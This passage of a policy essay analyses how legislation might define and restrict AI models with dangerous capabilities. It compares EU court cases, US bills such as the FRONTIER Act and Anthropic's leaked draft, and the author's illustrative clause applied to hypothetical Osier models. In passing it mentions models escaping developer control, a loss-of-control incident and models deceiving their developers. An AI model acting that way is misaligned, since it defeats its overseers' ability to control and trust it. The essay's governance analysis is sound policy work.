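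Nobody has challenged the AI Act's capability definition in court, since the Commission hasn't announced a designation. Challenges under the EU's digital platform laws give some idea of how a case might go. The Digital Markets Act presumes that a platform above certain thresholds for users and market value is a "gatekeeper" with extra duties. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, tried to rebut that presumption, and in July 2024 the General Court held that it hadn't supported its arguments well enough. A developer trying to rebut the AI Act's compute-based presumption would be in a similar position.

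The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando, an online fashion store, argued that most of its 83 million users shouldn't count, because the act concerned only those who saw material from outside sellers. In September 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission could count them all, because Zalando couldn't tell which users had seen that material. A developer that can't show that its model lacks a capability might lose for the same reason.

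When a model enters the systemic-risk class through its training compute, there is no designation for a court to annul, so its developer would probably have to challenge the Commission's rejection of its rebuttal of that classification. If the Commission later fines the developer, the Court of Justice can review the fine in full and cancel, reduce or increase it.

EU judges also demand more when the evidence is secret. The EU had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of terrorism. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that judges must be able to check whether enough evidence supports at least one of the reasons for a listing, even when the authorities cite security. Kadi won because the EU had produced no evidence for any of the reasons that were specific enough to check. If the Commission designated a model because of an intelligence report, it would have to let the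 judges see the report or defend the designation without it.

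## Combining the tests in one rule

Members of Congress proposed several tests for dangerous AI capabilities in 2026. None of their bills is known to combine present, past and perceived possession in one definition, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act uses something like all three in its section on emergency orders.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the bill with four colleagues from both parties. It went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

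The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination", a perceived test. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order before it lapses, with a written finding that gives facts and reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must apply them. The standard for a final order is closer to a present test, although it concerns risk rather than capability. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

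Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers any version made by changing the named model's weights, and any later model trained "in substantial part" on the named model's answers. Neither SB 1047 nor the EU guidelines deal with distillation so directly. The order still wouldn't cover Osier Mini, which already existed when the order arrived, unless the Secretary named it too. It probably wouldn't bind a rival that had distilled Osier Research either, since an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

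A developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill doesn't define, and must share all the information behind the order. Read literally, this disclosure requirement goes further than *Hesai*, which guaranteed only unclassified material. But the Secretary may choose the hearing officer, and no court can review a provisional order unless the developer claims that the law is unconstitutional. Without that claim, a developer may have to wait 45 days for a judge to review the order.

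A provisional order could last more than twice as long as the June controls on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days. But to issue one in June, the department would have had to state its preliminary reasons and what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days. The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June directive, because Lutnick's stated reason was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and government lawyers could have argued that this was a different ground.

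The bill's definition of catastrophic risk matters for Osier Research because, unlike California's, it includes help with a "cyber weapon" that isn't publicly available, even if a human directs the attack. The bill would also make loss of control reportable without an injury, which would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack. But all of this applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the Commerce Department could raise but not lower.

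The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes another route to an order. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside evaluators. An evaluator who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary. The evaluator's belief could start the process, but only the Secretary could restrict the model.

### Four other proposals

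The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which drew heavy criticism for overriding state laws, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Obernolte and Trahan released that draft on June 4. According to Roll Call (2026), it was 269 pages long and would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to a reprint on ArcaMax. State and international rules increasingly agree on published frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

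The draft's definitions were in some ways broader than the states'. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that catastrophic harm didn't have to come from a single incident, and that a critical safety incident didn't require actual harm. Without the single-incident requirement, the draft would have covered the earlier example of 100,000 small frauds. But it left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had yet proposed, but thought that, as written, its effect on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

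Two stronger proposals followed in the autumn. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would formalize what the Trump administration already does.

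The SAFE AI Act would let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would also require safety frameworks and incident reporting, and have outsiders check the companies' work.

The remaining proposal came from a company. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers.

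| | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July), provisional order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary determination; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Suspension or restriction for up to 45 days |
| FRONTIER Act (July), final order | The same | Commerce Secretary | Written finding with facts and reasons | The same for 90 days, renewable |
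| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | The government | No proof of danger needed, since release waits for approval | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" | The government | Not specified in the sponsors' announcement | Emergency power to stop the model; civil penalties for violations |
| Great American AI Act draft | Catastrophic risk, with no single-incident limit | Mainly the developer, through its framework | Not specified for the framework | Published framework |
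| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department petitions | The judge must be persuaded, "without deference" to the department | Court order blocking the model |

### The fight over Anthropic's threshold

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that under Anthropic's draft, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot joked in *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem.

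California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all use the same figures. But in SB 53 they mainly determine what a developer has to assess and report, while in Anthropic's draft they determine what the government may stop, which makes a cutoff much more troubling. The cutoff is also based on the size of the possible event, not the expected loss. A guaranteed loss of $900 million falls below it, but a 10% chance of losing $5 billion may be above it, even though the expected loss is only $500 million.

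The word "imminent" could matter more than the figures. A model released today might help someone build a biological weapon over the next year, in which case the risk already exists though the harm isn't imminent. If a judge read Anthropic's wording as requiring imminent harm, the government could rarely block a model for helping with slow projects, and building a weapon is usually slow. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because its definition of "imminent" includes present risks, even if the deaths would come later.

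The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures and the same adjective, so it and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in who must be convinced, and when. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act on a preliminary view and defend it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department must first build a detailed case and win it in court, where the judge must also consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would limit state courts too.

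Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after the June directive, because a court would have asked for the facts behind it. But courts can act quickly only when someone brings them evidence, and there is little evidence about a new model in its first weeks. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it, and he suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

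### Choices for the drafter

If every test has the same consequence, the choice between "and" and "or" matters less than it seems. An official who has proved that a model has a capability also believes it does. If the law then joins the present and perceived tests with "or", officials will always use the perceived test, because it is easier to meet. If the law joins them with "and", the perceived test adds nothing. Only the past test adds something, because it can cover a model that nobody suspects any longer. The main reason to put three tests in one rule is therefore to give them different consequences. The drafter should still write "any one or more", so that a court doesn't have to interpret "or" on its own, as happened in the drug cases.

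The law must also specify whose belief counts. A test based on the developer's belief rewards a company for not looking for dangerous capabilities. An independent evaluator may know more than an official, but Anthropic's draft allowed developers to pay their evaluators and set no licensing standards for them. Officials have public duties but also political motives, and their concerns differ. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Whoever decides, requiring them to put specific facts in writing limits the harm from a poor judgment, because someone else can check those facts.

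A test result's age should matter more when the result is negative. If a model could break into networks two years ago and nobody has changed it, it still can. A two-year-old test that found nothing is much weaker evidence, because testers now have better tools. A law could therefore let negative results expire after, say, a year, and keep positive ones until the developer shows that something has changed. Better defenses can make an old positive result less important, which is a reason to relax the restrictions but keep the result on record.

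The proposals on burden of proof range from the MONITOR Act, under which a developer can't release a model until it gets approval, to Anthropic's draft, under which the department must persuade a judge. A compromise is to split the burden by stage. The official would have to justify a suspicion or a finding, because the official is imposing something new, and the developer would have to justify lifting a finding, because it holds most of the evidence.

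Exit rules need deadlines as well as criteria. The FRONTIER Act requires each order to state what would end it and gives the Secretary 14 days to answer a developer's application. That deadline suits a short emergency order better than a petition claiming that training has removed a capability, because that claim could take months to check.

### Matching consequences to certainty

A law could use all three tests by making the consequences heavier as the evidence improves. Suspicion would lead to testing or a short stop on access, a record would lead to monitoring, and a proved capability would lead to restrictions. The FRONTIER Act does this only partly. A provisional order can impose everything a final order can, so better evidence makes the restrictions last longer but not more severe.

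Simple arithmetic supports the idea. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, *q* the chance that such a model would lead to a disaster that the measure would prevent, *L* the loss from the disaster and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *C*.

Suppose the disaster would cost $20 billion. A two-week hold costs $200 million and has a 10% chance of preventing the disaster if the model is dangerous, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 10%. A permanent ban costs $6 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing the disaster, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 60%. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a model with one positive test had about a 30% chance of having the capability, which would justify the hold but not the ban.

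The same formula gives the best argument against a strict ladder, because certainty is only one of its terms. If the disaster would cost $200 billion, the ban is worthwhile at 6%. If the developer is about to publish the weights, a hold may be the last chance to prevent any of the later harm, so *q* might be 50% rather than 10%, which makes the hold worthwhile at 2%. A law based only on the strength of the evidence would treat a hosted model, which the company can switch off, the same as one whose published weights can't be recalled. A better ladder would allow stronger measures on weaker evidence when the harm would be very large or a release irreversible.

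Critics of holds worry that officials will use them as punishment. The events of June make this hard to dismiss, since the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic and didn't restrict comparable models. Even a short hold could punish a company, which may lose customers or a launch date that it can't get back. The FRONTIER Act's ban on repeating a provisional order without materially different facts would help. So would publishing the reasons for every hold, which the act requires only for final orders. Governments can impose holds even without a legal procedure for them, as happened to Anthropic. According to a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Lieu cited the White House's clampdowns on OpenAI and Anthropic models while arguing for "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue ones.

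On the other hand, restrictions that depend on proof may come too late. OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm its suspicion about Astra, even with full access to the model and a strong team of testers. Some harms, like the Hugging Face hack, also start before release, so a rule that delays only the release wouldn't prevent them. And a developer that expects proof to bring restrictions has good reason to slow down testing. A law can reduce this problem by extending the hold whenever the developer causes a delay, though the two sides would then argue about who caused it.

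Even a cooperative developer needs someone to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement binds only "in proportion to" the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. It suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs. That may be true for frontier models, but it is less convincing for a law that also covers smaller models derived from them, because many more companies can make those.

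Monitoring based on a record is less controversial, but thousands of fine-tuned versions could inherit one parent model's record, and the few reports that matter might be lost among the rest. The case for matching consequences to certainty is therefore stronger for the first and last steps than for the middle one, unless the law limits how far a record carries over to later versions.

### An illustrative clause

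The following clause is the author's own illustration and doesn't come from any bill. "The Office" stands for whichever agency the legislature chooses.

> (1) This section covers a general-purpose AI model if any of these paragraphs applies:
>
> (a) the Office has found it more likely than not that the model has a hazardous capability;
>
> (b) the Office once made that finding about the model, or about another model whose weights or answers a developer used substantially in training it; or
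>
> (c) the Office has reason to suspect, on specific facts it gives in writing, that the model has a hazardous capability.
>
> (2) Under (c), the developer must let the Office test the model, and the Office may pause outside access once, for up to 14 days. Under (b), the developer must monitor for misuse, report incidents and have the model retested after any significant change. Under (a), nobody may use the model or provide access to it except under safeguards the Office has approved.
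>
> (3) Paragraph (b) stops applying when the developer shows that giving the model the capability would take about as much effort as giving it to a similar model with no such history.
>
> (4) A "hazardous capability" is the ability, ignoring any safeguards, to carry out or substantially help with a mass-casualty weapon attack or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, beyond what people could do without general-purpose AI models.

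The clause has no compute threshold, so it can cover a small model. Safeguards don't affect whether a model is covered, but they do affect what the developer may do with it, which is roughly the EU's approach. The clause uses the comparison from SB 1047's first version, so a model can't be excused on the grounds that others are equally dangerous.

### Applying it to Osier

In an earlier example, Osier Research took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Suppose instead that it took 3 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Osier Mini still took 6 × 10^24.

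The official who has heard about the security staff's finding can rely on it as a specific fact, so paragraph (c) covers Osier Research. The Office then runs its own test. If that test is also positive, and the two tests don't share the same faults, there is about a 77% chance that the model has the capability, going by the earlier example of 1,000 models. Paragraph (a) then applies, and even the company's own employees need approved safeguards to use the model.

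Paragraph (b) covers Osier Public as soon as the Office makes its finding about Osier Research. Because the two have the same underlying ability, the Office can easily make a separate finding about Osier Public. The company can then keep selling Osier Public if the Office approves the refusals and filter.

Osier Mini starts under paragraph (c) because it learned from Osier Research's answers, which is a reason to suspect that it has the capability. After the finding about its parent, paragraph (b) also covers it. If half of such models acquire the capability, the chance that Mini has it is about 89% after a positive test, and paragraph (a) applies. After a negative test, the chance is still about 18%, so the monitoring continues until the company meets the exit test.

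| | Illustrative clause | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osier Research | Testing, then restrictions if the Office confirms the finding | Not a frontier model | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities; duties to manage systemic risk |
| Osier Public | Possible 14-day pause, then sale with approved safeguards | Not a frontier model | Same model as Osier Research, same duties |
| Osier Mini | Testing and monitoring; restrictions after a positive test | Not a frontier model | Perhaps the same model; otherwise outside unless the Commission designates it |

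SB 53 would not cover any of the three models, even if the company published its staff's finding. Neither would the July text of the FRONTIER Act, so the Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order against any of them. AB 1's lower threshold of 10^25 would cover Osier Research and Osier Public, but not Osier Mini. The EU's rules cover the two larger models without requiring evidence of their hacking ability. This is quicker, but the rules would put much the same duties on an equally advanced model that was useless to attackers.

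The results reverse for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that nobody has tested or heard rumors about. SB 53 and the EU AI Act cover it from the start, but the illustrative clause doesn't, because the Office has no specific facts about it.

### Where the clause fails

That last case is a serious weakness. The clause lets the Office test models but doesn't require anyone to look for dangerous capabilities, so a developer that runs no tests and whose employees say nothing may never come under it. The clause would have to supplement a law like SB 53 that makes developers assess their models. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* suggests basic reporting above 10^25 operations and full transparency above 10^26, which would give the Office at least some facts about Osier Research, though Osier Mini would still fall below both thresholds.

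The pause also affects the wrong model, because it stops only outside access. Customers could lose Osier Public, which has safeguards, while employees keep using Osier Research, which has none. Extending the pause to internal use would fix this, but would also let an official halt a company's research on suspicion. A 14-day pause on a popular product is only four days shorter than the shutdown in June. Requiring written facts makes abuse easier to expose, but customers would already have lost access by the time a court ruled.

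Paragraph (b) traces a model's history back only one generation. If the company trains another model on Osier Mini's answers, and the Office has never made a finding about Mini, the new model has no record. A company could do this deliberately to give a model a clean record. Tracing every earlier generation would close that gap, but the rule would eventually cover a large share of all models, since developers often train on answers from one another's models. A rival that had secretly distilled Osier Research would also have no reason to admit it, and the Office might not be able to tell.

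The clause works worst for biological weapons. Testers can often confirm a hacking ability within days, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks and couldn't settle how much the models helped. A 14-day pause would end long before such a trial did. If the evidence then showed a 30% chance that the model could help someone cause mass casualties, the Office could keep testing it but couldn't restrict it, because 30% falls short of "more likely than not". Lowering the standard for the gravest harms would fix this, but the Office could then restrict models that probably don't have the capability.
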